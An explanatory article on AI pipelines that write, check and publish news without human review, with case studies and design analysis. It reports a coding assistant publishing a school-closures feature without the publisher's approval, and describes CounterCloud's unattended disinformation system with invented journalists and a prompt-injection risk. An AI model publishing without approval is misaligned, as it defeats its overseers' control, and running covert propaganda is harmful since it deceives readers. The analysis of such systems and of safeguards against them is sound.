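# AI pipelines that write, approve and publish content without human review

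## What does it mean for AI to write, approve and publish with no human review?

Software can now write and publish text without a person reading it first. One AI system drafts the text, another checks it, and a third posts it on a website or sends it out. Some news publishers do this openly. The same setup can also produce spam and covert propaganda.

Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, described Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site that publishes articles without human review. Every morning two AI agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system selects stories and writes them under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers then check the facts and block any article in which they detect a mistake. The system publishes the rest. Emilio Salmeri, the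 software developer who publishes the site, does not select, review or approve stories before publication.

Salmeri does set the rules. Under the charter, the site carries no crime or court reporting, medical advice or dosage information. Salmeri told Kahn that he is responsible for what appears. A publisher in that position can also correct or withdraw a story afterwards. So "no human review" means that no person checks a story before it is published, though people may exercise plenty of judgment before and after that point.

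### The parts of a pipeline

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, summarise or assess a passage on instruction. By itself it only returns text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a publishing system, over several steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. OpenAI teaches newsroom staff to set up a cautious version, an assistant that summarises their calendar, email, chat and documents in a short morning brief but takes no action on its own.

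A pipeline is a sequence of steps in which each agent's output is the next one's input. The sequence may be fixed, or it may adapt during the work. A publishing pipeline has to generate the text, approve it and distribute it. The approval step is the gate, which decides whether a draft goes on to publication. A language model that scores, corrects or approves drafts is a model reviewer, which researchers often call an LLM (large language model) judge.

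AI checks can be blocking or advisory. A blocking check, such as the one Redazione Zero's verifiers perform, prevents a draft that fails from being published, while an advisory check only records the problem. Daily News, an American platform for small local papers, has AI score each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, it does so after publication. Two publishers could therefore both truthfully advertise that AI checks every story, even if only one of them blocks stories that fail.

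Writing, approving and publishing don't require three separate models. RCTV (2026) describes itself as an AI-native publication, meaning an outlet that built its workflow around AI agents from the start. It says that one agent researches and drafts the articles, while an "Editor-in-Chief Agent" both assigns coverage and does the final review, then commits articles to publication.

It helps to distinguish writing, approving and publishing because mistakes in them have different consequences. A bad draft harms nobody until it is published. The damage then depends on the channel, because a publisher can correct a web page but can't recall an email that has reached ten thousand inboxes.

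### Where the people are

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each item before it is published. Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, described a similar principle to Columbia Journalism Review, that nothing reaches readers without human oversight, though "oversight" can mean less than approving each item.

With a human *on the loop*, a person watches the system and can intervene, but the system publishes items without waiting for approval. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows this in some cases, such as chatbot answers, which a newsroom may publish without prior review if the tools have clear safeguards and the editorial team monitors them regularly. When no human is involved at all, nobody approves the items or monitors the system.

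Actual outlets do not always fit these categories. Whether Redazione Zero has a human on the loop or none depends on how closely Salmeri reads the site, which cannot be determined from the charter. RuntimeWire, an American technology-news outlet, is even harder to classify. Its founder, Ryan Merket, announced it in an email that promised "a human editor making the final call", yet Ingram, in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, wrote that many of its articles go out automatically or with minimal oversight. Both descriptions may be fair. In one case that Kahn recounts, Merket used considerable judgment in choosing what to cover but had very little time to read the result. He spotted a disclosure in the transcript of a conference talk, fed the transcript to the system, and judged the story newsworthy and the public record strong enough to publish. The first version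 was live about six minutes after the transcript went in.

"Human checkpoint" is the broader term for any point at which a person reviews all items, a sample or only the riskiest. A claim of human oversight becomes informative once the publisher states where in the pipeline the checkpoint is and whether the reviewer can still stop an item from being published.

### From earnings reports to CounterCloud

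Publishing without review is older than today's language models. In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began to automate its reports on company earnings. According to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Automated Insights provided software that turned figures from Zacks Investment Research into stories of 150 to 300 words within seconds, using a structure it had worked out with AP. AP's reporters had been writing about 300 such stories a quarter, and the agency expected the software to produce up to 4,400.

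Beaujon (2014) reported in July that AP staff had checked every automated story published so far, and that some had gone out unchanged while others had contained small bugs. Each story carried a note that Automated Insights had generated it automatically from Zacks data. During the test period, five reporters compared the drafts with the companies' press releases. By October 2014 the stories were going directly to the wire, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. AP's stated plan for that stage was to spot-check the feed, so its journalists had moved from in the loop to on the loop within about three months.

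The results seem to have been good. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an update published once output had passed 3,000 stories a quarter, the AP editor Philana Patterson said that the automated reports had far fewer errors than the handwritten ones, and that wrong numbers in the data caused almost all the errors that remained. Patterson gave no error counts, but the claim is believable because the software could only put new figures into templates that AP's staff had already tested. In effect, the staff had reviewed the stories in advance. Nobody can do that for a language model, because it composes each article afresh and can get a fact wrong even when its source material is right.

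In November 2022 the American technology site CNET began using an AI engine it had designed to draft short explainers on personal finance, at times as many as 12 a day, as Fogden reported in *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles* (2023). A search-engine specialist, Gael Breton, noticed the articles in January 2023. After someone outside CNET pointed out a substantial error, its editors reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. A few needed substantial correction. Others had smaller faults, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names, and some contained phrases that closely matched other publishers' work. CNET said that its plagiarism checker had missed these phrases or that the editor had not used it properly.

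CNET's editors generated the drafts of these articles with the tool, then edited and expanded them before publication, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, also wrote in a post quoted in MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* that a human editor reviews and modifies every article. Human review therefore let errors through at CNET, while AP reported rare mistakes with nobody reading each story. The two tasks were very different, since explaining a financial product leaves far more room for error than reporting a company's net income. Still, CNET's experience is a reason not to treat an editor's sign-off as proof that the mistakes were caught. In June 2023 the site adopted a policy that no story would come entirely from an AI tool.

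CounterCloud, an experiment from the same year, deliberately removed people from the sequence. In *Hacking Reality*, a conference talk about the project, Banias (2023) observed that nearly all AI-based disinformation campaigns of the time still needed human interaction and support. An anonymous engineer who goes by "Neapaw" wanted to see whether a campaign could run without them. According to PGI, a British security consultancy, the system continually collected articles from a set list of outlets, including RT, Sputnik and The Daily Beast. When it identified an article with a narrative it was meant to counter, it generated a rebuttal, attributed it to an invented journalist and posted it on the CounterCloud website, along with reader comments. A parallel process handled posts on Twitter. The political line was pro-American, pro-Biden, anti-Russian and anti-Trump, which the developer described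 as a test case.

One component, called "gatekeeper", did a different job from Redazione Zero's verifiers. It selected which incoming articles were worth replying to (a report of a football score, for example, would not be) and did not check whether the rebuttals were accurate.

Two people built CounterCloud in two months, and it cost less than $400 a month to run. It produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, and in one test it ran for three days with no human interaction. The developer's stated purpose was at first to find out whether the system everyone was discussing would work in practice, and later to argue for showing people how it works so that they would recognise what it produces. The writer Boucher thought it was the first publicly known system of its kind, but warned that intelligence agencies had probably built one earlier (*In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation &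 CounterCloud*).

CounterCloud showed that software could find, rebut and post political articles cheaply and unattended. It could not show that anyone would have read them or changed their mind, because the site stayed behind a password and the system never sent its tweets. The developer judged the output convincing 90% of the time, but did not state how this was measured.

In CounterCloud, the language model supplied text and judgments, and the developer had to write and maintain the code that fetched articles and posted replies. Such systems soon became easy to set up. In June 2024, a reporter at 404 Media set up an entirely autonomous news site, running on ChatGPT, for $365.63. The site did not need one of the most advanced models. It published 53 articles in one day, including an uncredited rip-off of a story the reporter had published in 404 Media that morning.

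Tools gave models a larger role, because a model with access to a publishing system can publish text as well as write it. It can also help determine the next step. In a 2026 experiment on a simulated social platform, Olejnik had software observe the state of a campaign, select an action from a permitted set and generate text only if the action required it. People set the goals and the limits. Whether a model can distribute content now depends largely on its permissions. OpenAI's morning-brief assistant already reads email and documents, and it differs from an agent that answers the email mostly in what its owner has allowed it to do.

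### Honest and deceptive use

Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, distinguishes misinformation, false or misleading information shared without harmful intent, from disinformation, which is intentionally fabricated or manipulated. AI agents can produce both. Bad actors can use them to enlarge disinformation campaigns, and ordinary users can unintentionally spread falsehoods through them.

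Readers cannot tell from an article's accuracy what kind of operation produced it. CNET published errors unintentionally. In contrast, OpenAI, investigating a Russian influence operation (a coordinated, usually covert, effort to shape public opinion), found a front website filled with authentic scholarship. One article, apparently copied from the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The text may have been sound, but the site misled readers about who was addressing them.

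By that test, AP's labelled earnings stories are honest automation and CounterCloud's invented journalists are not, but many cases fall in between. CNET attributed its explainers to "CNET Money Staff", and readers could learn of the AI only by clicking on that byline (Fortune, 2023). Guglielmo denied that CNET had acted secretly and preferred the word "quietly". The same Fortune article covered Sports Illustrated pieces published under the names of reporters who did not exist. Boucher expected money to be a more common motive for deception than politics, with operators testing which opinions drew the most traffic and publishing those, whether or not they believed them.

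The distinction matters most for remedies. A publisher like Salmeri wants to know about errors, so a better verifier, a well-placed editor or a visible label can help. Someone running a covert campaign has no use for a label, and a better verifier would only make the propaganda harder to fault. Outsiders have to stop that person, such as the platforms that carry the posts or the AI companies that can close an account. But closing accounts doesn't stop someone from using an open-source model, which needs no account with an AI company. CounterCloud's developer also ran the system on one for two days and found that it worked almost as well.

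## How does such a pipeline work, step by step?

RuntimeWire is a good example to follow from start to finish because its founder has explained how he built it. According to *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026), one person runs the site with a few thousand lines of TypeScript code, which collects possible stories, selects some and publishes them. Three agents do the editorial work, and Merket named them after the newsroom jobs they take over: assignment editor, reporter and copy desk.

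A story may enter the pipeline as a thread of social media posts, become a row in a database, then an article, then a video and a line in an email. Each stage can use only the previous stage's output, so details lost early are hard to recover.

### Collecting and selecting

Every 30 seconds, a program called a poller checks which sources are due for a visit. The sources are RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's newest articles), web pages, and posts on the social networks X and Threads. When one process claims a source, the others skip it, so overlapping rounds don't collect the same material twice. On X, the software collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the first post is often only the hook.

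The pipeline then saves each item in a database table with the status labels "new" and "pending". A simple pattern-matching rule also assigns it a rough category, such as funding or products, based on its wording. In a design like this, each stage looks for items with the status it handles, does its work, and changes the status so that the next stage can find them.

The item includes its text and source, but it can easily lose context, such as replies that disputed the thread. A poller also cannot collect anything that nobody has put online. Merket accepts this limit, writing that humans are still needed for deep scoops that require a reporter to call fifteen people.

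In the next step, selection, the assignment editor takes up to 25 candidates per round, drops any older than about 48 hours and passes the rest to a language model. In the May 2026 configuration, this was GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model from OpenAI. Models at this stage classify the candidates, remove duplicates and score them, so that news of a funding round ranks differently from a rewritten press release.

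Duplicates are easy to remove when two items share a web address, but harder when two sites report the same funding round in different words. Developers often convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. A model can also compare the items within a batch. A duplicate that arrives an hour later will be in a different batch, so the software also has to compare new items with those it has already handled. A second report may add a denial or an independent source, so a well-designed pipeline merges the two reports and keeps both links.

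This step passes on the item with a category and a score, but may not pass on the reasons for the score. Rejected items are no longer visible. The age limit can also exclude real news. If someone files a lawsuit on Friday and nobody notices until Monday, the original filing is already too old, and the pipeline can pick up the story only from a newer item.

Merket told Ingram that RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, to about the start of August 2026, or 2.3% of 71,796 stories. Ingram described all 71,796 as written, but in Merket's account selection comes before drafting, so the larger number may count candidates, most of which were never drafted. The low acceptance rate is evidence that the filter is strict, but not necessarily that it is good. To judge that, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected items and see how many deserved publication.

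### Drafting and checking

The reporter agent turns the selected material into an article, and this step loses the most information. A 10,000-word conference talk might become a 1,500-word story, and a claim hedged with "may" in the source can appear as fact in the draft.

How useful the checker is depends on what it receives. If it gets only the draft, it can look for contradictions and compare the claims with what the model learned in training, which helps little with very recent events. If it also gets the sources, it can check whether they support each statement. This is easier when the reporter agent attaches a source to every claim, because the checker doesn't have to search a long transcript for a supporting sentence that may not be there.

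Even a checker that has the sources can miss errors that were already in them. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026) describes Tucson Daily Brief, a local site in Arizona. Its publisher, Nicholas De Leon, built software that transcribes streamed public meetings and drafts reports from the transcripts. The transcription can mangle Spanish-language names. A model that compared the report with the transcript would find the same wrong name in both and pass it. To catch the error, a checker would need the audio, a printed agenda or some other record of the name. De Leon edits and approves these reports himself.

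Merket wrote that RuntimeWire's server also compares every input and output with a schema, which specifies the fields a record must contain and the type of value each must hold. This kind of check takes little computation and always gives the same result for the same data. It can stop an article that has no headline or has a word where the funding amount should be, but it won't catch a funding amount of $50 million that should be $5 million.

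### Publishing, promoting and correcting

The pipeline usually publishes an article by sending one request to the website's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets other software operate the site. The request contains the headline, text, tags and image, along with a credential proving that the sender may publish. The website then marks the article as published and adds it to the home page and feeds. RuntimeWire can publish immediately or queue the article for a scheduled time.

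Readers see only the fields that the page displays. The scores, the checker's comments and the earlier drafts stay in the database, if the developer keeps them. A story that barely passed its checks therefore looks the same as one that passed easily.

RuntimeWire then promotes the story. The software makes a narrated video, posts it to YouTube and X, adds an episode to a podcast feed and emails a recap to subscribers. Each of these is a new text, usually shorter than the article, and needs its own check. An article may say that a lawsuit alleges bribery, while a one-line post about it mentions the bribery but not the lawsuit. Some operators add a human check at this stage. RunAgentRun's *How We Built an Agent-Run News Site in 24 Hours* (2026) describes a site with an autonomous publishing schedule, yet the site advertises its weekly email digest as written by an AI agent and "checked by a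 human". A human check makes sense there because an email can't be corrected once it is sent.

A correction has to go through the same steps again, because changing the web page doesn't change the video, the podcast or the email. If the pipeline uses its own archive for background, the mistake can also reappear in a later article unless someone corrects the stored record.

The record of a correction is also easy to lose. According to The Sam Ellis Show, a coding assistant once published a feature on proposed school closures without De Leon's specific approval, and it included a school that the district had already taken off its list. De Leon withdrew the feature and put a new one at the same address. The new page did not mention the first, so a reader who followed an old link would have found accurate information but no sign of the earlier error.

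Merket told Kahn that RuntimeWire has a correction process and that he is responsible for fixing wrong or unfair stories. Ingram found that Merket publicises the site's misses as well as its scoops. Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals at Redazione Zero, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### Six minutes at Black Hat

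RuntimeWire's best-known story began with a transcript supplied by Merket, not with the poller, and went online about six minutes after he supplied it. In August 2026, OpenAI's security staff gave a surprise talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, about how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The staff disclosed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. Merket was not at the conference. Salkever's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* reports that Merket saw an OpenAI executive posting about the session on X and took a transcript of the livestream during the talk.

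Once he decided the disclosure was news, the agents compared the transcript with information about the speakers, official material and existing records of the incident. Their article appeared more than three hours before one from WIRED, which was among the quickest outlets with a reporter in the room.

Merket told Kahn that the process is fast because the reporting infrastructure exists before the news arrives. He also said the system holds a story if the evidence is thin, nobody can verify the account or a central fact has no attributable source. Ingram put the article at about 1,500 words and found it clear and comprehensive, with facts that had not appeared elsewhere. Reading 1,500 words takes just over six minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so Merket could not have read the whole article before it went out unless the first version was much shorter.

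The episode is strong evidence that agents can research and write a usable story very quickly, but weaker evidence that they can find one. Merket did the work of the poller and the assignment editor by noticing the post, obtaining the transcript and recognising its importance, and left the rest to the software.

The article was also far from typical. The site's 205,000 page views over those 11 weeks average about 126 per article. Merket has said that some stories get virtually no traffic while the hits draw tens of thousands of readers, so the typical article probably gets fewer than 126 views. Still, even before Black Hat, Merket had counted more than 35 mentions of the site on Techmeme, a widely read aggregator of technology news. The routine work takes little of his time. Ingram recounts that Merket published more than 80 articles during a week of camping in Big Bend National Park, managing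 the site from his phone through iMessage.

### Design choices that decide whether a person is needed

A pipeline can run unattended if the software can decide what to do with every draft, including the bad ones. That decision depends on several design choices.

A check writes a result into the article's record, perhaps "pass" or "fail" with a list of problems. A failed check blocks publication only if the publishing step reads that result and stops unless it finds a pass, so a single line of code can turn an advisory check into a blocking one.

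Developers also have to decide what happens when the checker gives no result, for instance because the model provider's service is down. A system that "fails closed" holds the article until the check has run, while one that "fails open" publishes it anyway. Failing open keeps a news site publishing during an outage, but neither the checker nor a person has reviewed those articles.

When the checker blocks a draft, the software can use a retry loop instead of sending the draft to a person. It returns the draft to the writing agent with the checker's objections, and the agent revises it and submits it again. This can repair real faults, but it also gives a bad draft several chances to get through. Suppose a draft contains an error that the writing agent never fixes, and the checker misses that error 10% of the time. If each check is independent, the chance that the error gets through is 10%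 with one attempt, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, with five. In practice the checks are not fully independent, and a revision may remove the error, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Limiting the number of retries reduces this risk. After the last attempt, the software can discard the article or hold it for an editor.

Score thresholds work in a similar way. At Moj Kraj, a Croatian local-news site, the developer scores drafts on factors that include neutrality, and Abu-Fadel reports that only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 daily drafts pass. A site with that many drafts can discard some good ones, so it doesn't need a person to review borderline cases. How a site combines the scores also matters. If it required an average of at least 8 out of 10 across four scores, a draft with three 10s and a 3 for accuracy would pass with 8.25. A separate minimum for accuracy would stop that draft.

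Another option is to sort stories by risk. Merket told Kahn that his responsibility includes deciding what the system can publish automatically. De Leon reads the meeting reports before publication, but nobody checks the morning roundup, which draws on other outlets' reporting and official releases, before it goes out. A publisher might also sort by legal risk, publishing a funding announcement at once but holding an accusation against a named person.

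Such a rule makes the risk classifier part of the gate. If the classifier marks a dangerous story as safe, the person who should have read it never sees it. Dangerous stories that look routine are the hardest to classify. For example, RuntimeWire has covered a lawsuit in which X accuses a former manager of bribing employees to restore scam accounts. An article like that may simply summarize a court document, but it can do serious harm if it gets a name or an allegation wrong.

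### Who holds permission to publish

The most dependable way to keep an agent from publishing without approval is to withhold the credential it needs to publish, because any publishing request it makes without the credential will fail. Instructions to wait for approval are less dependable, because an agent that has the credential can still publish if it misreads or disregards them.

Publishing systems support this separation. In WordPress, for example, a "contributor" account can write drafts but cannot publish them, whereas an "author" account can publish its own posts. If a developer gives the writing agent a contributor account, someone or something with a more powerful account must publish its drafts. That can be an editor, or a short program that publishes only articles with a recorded pass.

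Restricting the credential also helps protect against prompt injection, in which a language model treats text on a web page as an instruction. If the agent that reads web pages can also publish, an outsider's text could influence what goes on the site. Keeping those two abilities in separate components limits the damage. At RCTV, the agent that gives final approval also commits the article to publication, so there is no such second barrier.

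After the school-closures feature, De Leon began to require explicit approval before the assistant changes anything readers can see. If this requirement is only a line in the assistant's instructions, it makes a repeat less likely, whereas enforcing it through a restriction on the assistant's account would prevent one.

### Fixed sequences and orchestrating agents

Paxrel's *How I Built an Autonomous AI Newsletter Pipeline* (2026) describes a pipeline that produces and sends a newsletter about AI agents three times a week without a person touching the content. It has four stages, each with its own script, and the scripts run in the same order for every issue. The first stage gathers items from at least 11 feeds.

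RunAgentRun gives one agent a larger role. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, designed and built the site and now supervises it, while MiniMax-M3, a cheaper model, does the daily work. This division saves money because the expensive model handles only planning and supervision. The site also has what it calls a "grounding gate". A text is grounded when its source material supports its statements.

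An agent that chooses the next step is usually called an orchestrator. If a story has one weak source, the orchestrator can search for another source, have the writing agent narrow the claim, or abandon the story. A fixed sequence can do these things only if its developer foresaw the situation and wrote a branch for it.

A flexible orchestrator, however, may take two similar stories through different steps, so a developer learns less about one from testing the other, and a long search can multiply the cost. The orchestrator also needs an accurate record of what it has already done. At The Raytrace, his video-game news site, De Leon tried letting software make decisions he had previously made himself, including whether to email a company. The Sam Ellis Show reports that two requests about the same story went out. A fixed script can make this mistake too, and the usual remedy for both is to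 have the sending tool check for an existing request and refuse to send another.

The greater danger is that an orchestrator may skip the gate if fact-checking is one of its optional tools. A fixed sequence avoids this because the code runs the check every time. Developers can combine the two designs by letting the agent decide how to research and revise a story while ordinary code controls the final check and the publishing credential. RuntimeWire already mixes the two to some extent, since fixed code sets the polling interval, batch size and age limit, and models make the judgments within those bounds.

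### What an item costs

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. OpenAI launched GPT-5 mini in 2025 at $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. Later that year, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, at $5 per million read and $25 per million written. Prices change often, but these give a reasonable range for an estimate.

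As an example, a pipeline might write a 1,500-word article (about 2,000 tokens) from 20,000 tokens of source material. We assume that it screens 44 candidates for each article it publishes, which is RuntimeWire's ratio if the 71,796 stories were candidates. We also assume that each candidate takes 500 tokens to read and 100 to assess.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost with GPT-5 mini | Cost with Claude Opus 4.5 |
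|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 44 candidates | 22,000 | 4,400 | 1.4 cents | 22 cents |
| Drafting | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.9 cents | 15 cents |
| Checking against sources | 22,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Revising | 23,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Total | 87,000 | 9,400 | 4.1 cents | 67 cents |

Many models also produce reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as written text. Another 20,000 tokens of reasoning would add 4 cents with the small model and 50 cents with the large one. The language-model work for an article still costs between a few cents and a little over a dollar. An extra round of checking and revising costs less than 2 cents with the small model and 30 cents with the large one, so expense is a poor reason to leave out a blocking check.

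RuntimeWire actually spends more than the estimate. Merket put the running cost at about $100 a day, according to Ingram. If that figure held throughout the first 11 weeks, the site spent about $7,700, or $4.73 per published article and just under 4 cents per page view. In the camping week, when the site published a little over 80 articles, each would have cost nearly $9. The estimate is probably lower because the table leaves out costs such as video, narration, hosting and more extensive research. CounterCloud, which produced little besides text, cost less than 67 cents per article in 2023, even if its whole budget went on the 20 articles a day and none on the tweets.

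RuntimeWire published about 21 articles a day over the 11 weeks. If an editor spent 20 minutes comparing each one with its sources, the review would take seven hours a day. At $30 an hour, it would cost $10 an article, about twice what the site spends on everything else.

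## Who runs these pipelines, and what has gone wrong?

Few AI-native newsrooms could pay an editor for seven hours a day, because the ones that journalists have examined closely are little more than a founder and some software. Kahn interviewed the people behind five of them for a survey that the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published in October 2026. The five are RuntimeWire and Tucson Daily Brief in the United States, Redazione Zero in Italy, Moj Kraj in Croatia and Journal Métro in Canada.

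Kahn put the worldwide number of outlets built around AI agents at about 30. That figure comes from J·Index, a database that the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya built to track how news organisations use AI. It has examples from 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*. The database has thousands of entries, so outlets built around agents can make up only a percent or two of them. An outlet that hides its use of AI is unlikely to be included, so 30 is best read as the number of publishers known to work this way.

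### From no review to a final human editor

Redazione Zero is the most automated of these pipelines. Two agents gather material, which then goes through verifiers that can block it, and a final AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. That editorial warrants some caution, because a model can plausibly explain a selection without describing what actually caused it.

The site's charter bans crime and court reporting and medical advice, and requires that minors never be identifiable. Emilio Salmeri, the publisher, told Kahn that the strictest rules cover the areas where his own responsibility is greatest. Such a ban probably protects people better than another round of fact-checking would, since a site that never reports arrests cannot name the wrong suspect. But the system still has to recognise banned subjects, and a story about a mayor's resignation may turn into court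 reporting partway through.

Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, according to Abu-Fadel. Salmeri makes the final decision, on the principle that "the system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct". The site has published four corrections, one of which involved a misinterpreted fact-check. A model can easily make this mistake because a fact-checking article has to repeat a false claim to refute it.

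Four corrections don't show that the site's error rate is low. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many articles the site has published and checking the ones that nobody challenged, because the corrections depend on readers noticing mistakes and writing in. Salmeri described the project as still at the stage of finding out how well it can work.

Tucson Daily Brief divides its output by risk. It publishes the morning roundup automatically, but Nicholas De Leon checks every report on a public meeting. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models drafts those reports from the meeting transcripts. Abu-Fadel reports that De Leon told Kahn the drafts are about 90% ready to publish. The remaining tenth may well matter most, because it includes the names that the transcription gets wrong.

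The arrangement lets one person cover the business of four municipalities, much of which would otherwise go unreported. TWiT's *Building an AI-Driven Local Newspaper* reports an AI bill of roughly $40 a month, compared with $100 a day at RuntimeWire. De Leon told Monroy, a reporter at the Tucson television station KGUN, that the site loses about $50 a month.

Published accounts of De Leon's checking don't quite agree. Monroy writes that De Leon checks the facts two or three times before anything is published, which can't be true of the automatic items. TWiT's summary describes the site as covering local news "entirely with affordable AI" but also calls human review critical. De Leon was more precise when he told Monroy, "Half the site I am either writing or editing myself." He added that he would not be comfortable leaving all of it to AI. All three accounts were themselves produced partly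 with AI. TWiT labels its summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed, KGUN used AI to turn a broadcast report into text, and the site that ran Abu-Fadel's article drafts such posts with AI before its editors revise them.

At Journal Métro, in Montreal, a person reads everything. Journal Métro's *Politique d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) promises that a member of the staff rereads, verifies and approves all AI content before publication, including advertisements. It also reserves certain subjects for human journalists:

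- investigations, interviews and analysis of complex subjects
- events that need coverage on the spot or live
- human tragedies, such as murders and fatal accidents
- civil and criminal trials, except for judgments that a court has posted online

The exception for judgments is sensible because an editor can check the draft line by line against the published judgment, whereas no such document exists for a day of testimony. Articles generated mainly by AI carry a label and no author's name, so they can't be credited to invented reporters, as articles on other sites have been.

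The outlet's weak point is capacity, because its editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is its only human employee. Its promise of full review depends on how many drafts he can read properly in a day. He also has to cover the reserved subjects, unless the paper uses freelancers or leaves those subjects uncovered.

The Belgian group Mediahuis publishes about 25 titles, among them De Standaard, De Telegraaf and the Irish Independent, and employs some 2,000 journalists. In February 2026 Ana Jakimovska, its head of AI strategy, presented an experiment in automating what the company calls first-line news, meaning routine reports of events. Tobitt reports in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* that the company is building a large database of sources such as parliaments, news agencies, think tanks and politicians' social media accounts. Commissioning agents,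 each set up for one of the group's brands, pick stories that would suit its readers and have public value. Other agents write the story, find pictures, and check for legal problems and factual errors. A monitoring agent then follows the public discussion, and when opinion becomes polarised it sends an editor the outline of a possible opinion piece.

A human reviews each story and presses the publish button. Jakimovska says the fact-checking agent will "spit out any worrying things", so its findings are advice to the reviewer. The design therefore relies heavily on this final reviewer, who receives a finished, illustrated article that several agents have already passed. How much the reviewer catches will depend on the time allowed for each story, which Mediahuis has not published. Jakimovska reported "very encouraging results" but gave no figures. Carter writes in *From experimentation to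 adoption* that by the middle of 2026 the company was still exploring how far to take the idea, and limited AI-written content to first-line news under strict human oversight.

Large publishers seem to be settling on human review as the last step before publication. Opy Morales, director of AI strategy at Infobae, one of the most widely read Spanish-language news sites, told Aspen Digital that AI never publishes directly there. But the industry has no common standard for supervising agents, so each publisher decides what counts as oversight.

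No independent audit compares error rates across these outlets, so nobody can yet say which arrangement makes the fewest mistakes. Abu-Fadel points out that Kahn's feature did not check their accuracy either. An auditor could do this without much difficulty by taking a random sample of a few hundred articles from each site, comparing every factual claim with its source, and counting the errors by severity. The sites would need to be matched by subject, or Redazione Zero would have an advantage simply because it avoids court stories. Until then, the evidence consists of founders' claims about their own work and errors that outsiders happen to notice.

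### Newsletters, podcasts and anonymous sites

Good Daily, one of the largest automated publishers by number of editions, was a network of local email newsletters with names like Good Day Walla Walla and Daily Rio Rancho. Its founder, Matthew Henderson, ran it alone with almost complete automation, as the Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, noted when it found an edition for its own town. Nieman Lab (2025) logged 337 editions in 47 states, including 31 in Texas, and Henderson confirmed a total of 355.

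Most complaints about Good Daily concerned how it presented itself and who profited. Blum reports in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters* that the newsletters claimed to be produced locally, went to people who had not subscribed, and carried testimonials supposedly from residents. They drew on local outlets' reporting while asking readers for donations and selling advertising. The Limestone Post found that Bloomington got very little in return, either in traffic to its news sites or in gifts to its charities. Better fact-checking would not have fixed these problems, because a newsletter can summarise the local paper accurately and still mislead readers about who is writing to them.

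After Good Daily was exposed, 6AM City, which publishes local newsletters across the United States, bought it and made Henderson its vice president of engineering. Owens (2025) reported in *How a local newsletter company is leveraging AI* that the company was using AI by December 2025 to start daily newsletters in towns of as few as 20,000 people for "pennies a day". 6AM City calls these places seed markets and does not immediately hire editors for them. Ryan Heafy, a co-founder, insists that the aim is not to replace journalists but to build a network that could eventually support many community editors.

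Patch, an older hyperlocal company, moved into even smaller communities. Its service, PatchAM, starts generating a newsletter for a community as soon as one person signs up. Columbia Journalism Review reported that it had reached 14,000 communities and nearly a million subscribers, or about 70 per community. Advertising to 70 people will not pay for an editor, so most of these places would realistically have no newsletter without automation. The content is also fairly low-risk, since it is mostly links to other outlets, automated event calendars and posts from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. But a neighbour's post may accuse someone, and an automated newsletter can repeat the accusation to a second, larger audience.

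Podcasts follow the same economics. Inception Point AI, an American company, was producing about 3,000 episodes a week in 2025, hosted by synthetic voices with invented personalities. The Hollywood Reporter put the cost at a dollar or less per episode, so an episode could be profitable with about 20 listeners. If episodes averaged ten minutes, one week's output would take 500 hours to hear, and the company's eight staff would have only 320 hours if they worked 40-hour weeks. They could not have reviewed every episode in full. An operator at that scale has to choose harmless subjects, check only a sample, or trust the software.

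Other sites imitate newsrooms and invent their staff. We-News, in Italy, has columnists such as "Marco Ferretti" on sport and "Luca Moretti" on local news, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* reports that AI generates the articles, bylines and pictures. One story about Corsico, an inland town on the edge of Milan, appeared with a picture of a seaside village. Anyone who knew the area would have rejected the picture, and a rule against using artificial images for real places would have prevented it. Italy's Order of Journalists and its journalists' union, the FNSI, have lodged complaints and want the site closed. Redazione Zero, also in Italy, has no more human review than We-News, but it tells readers that it is automated.

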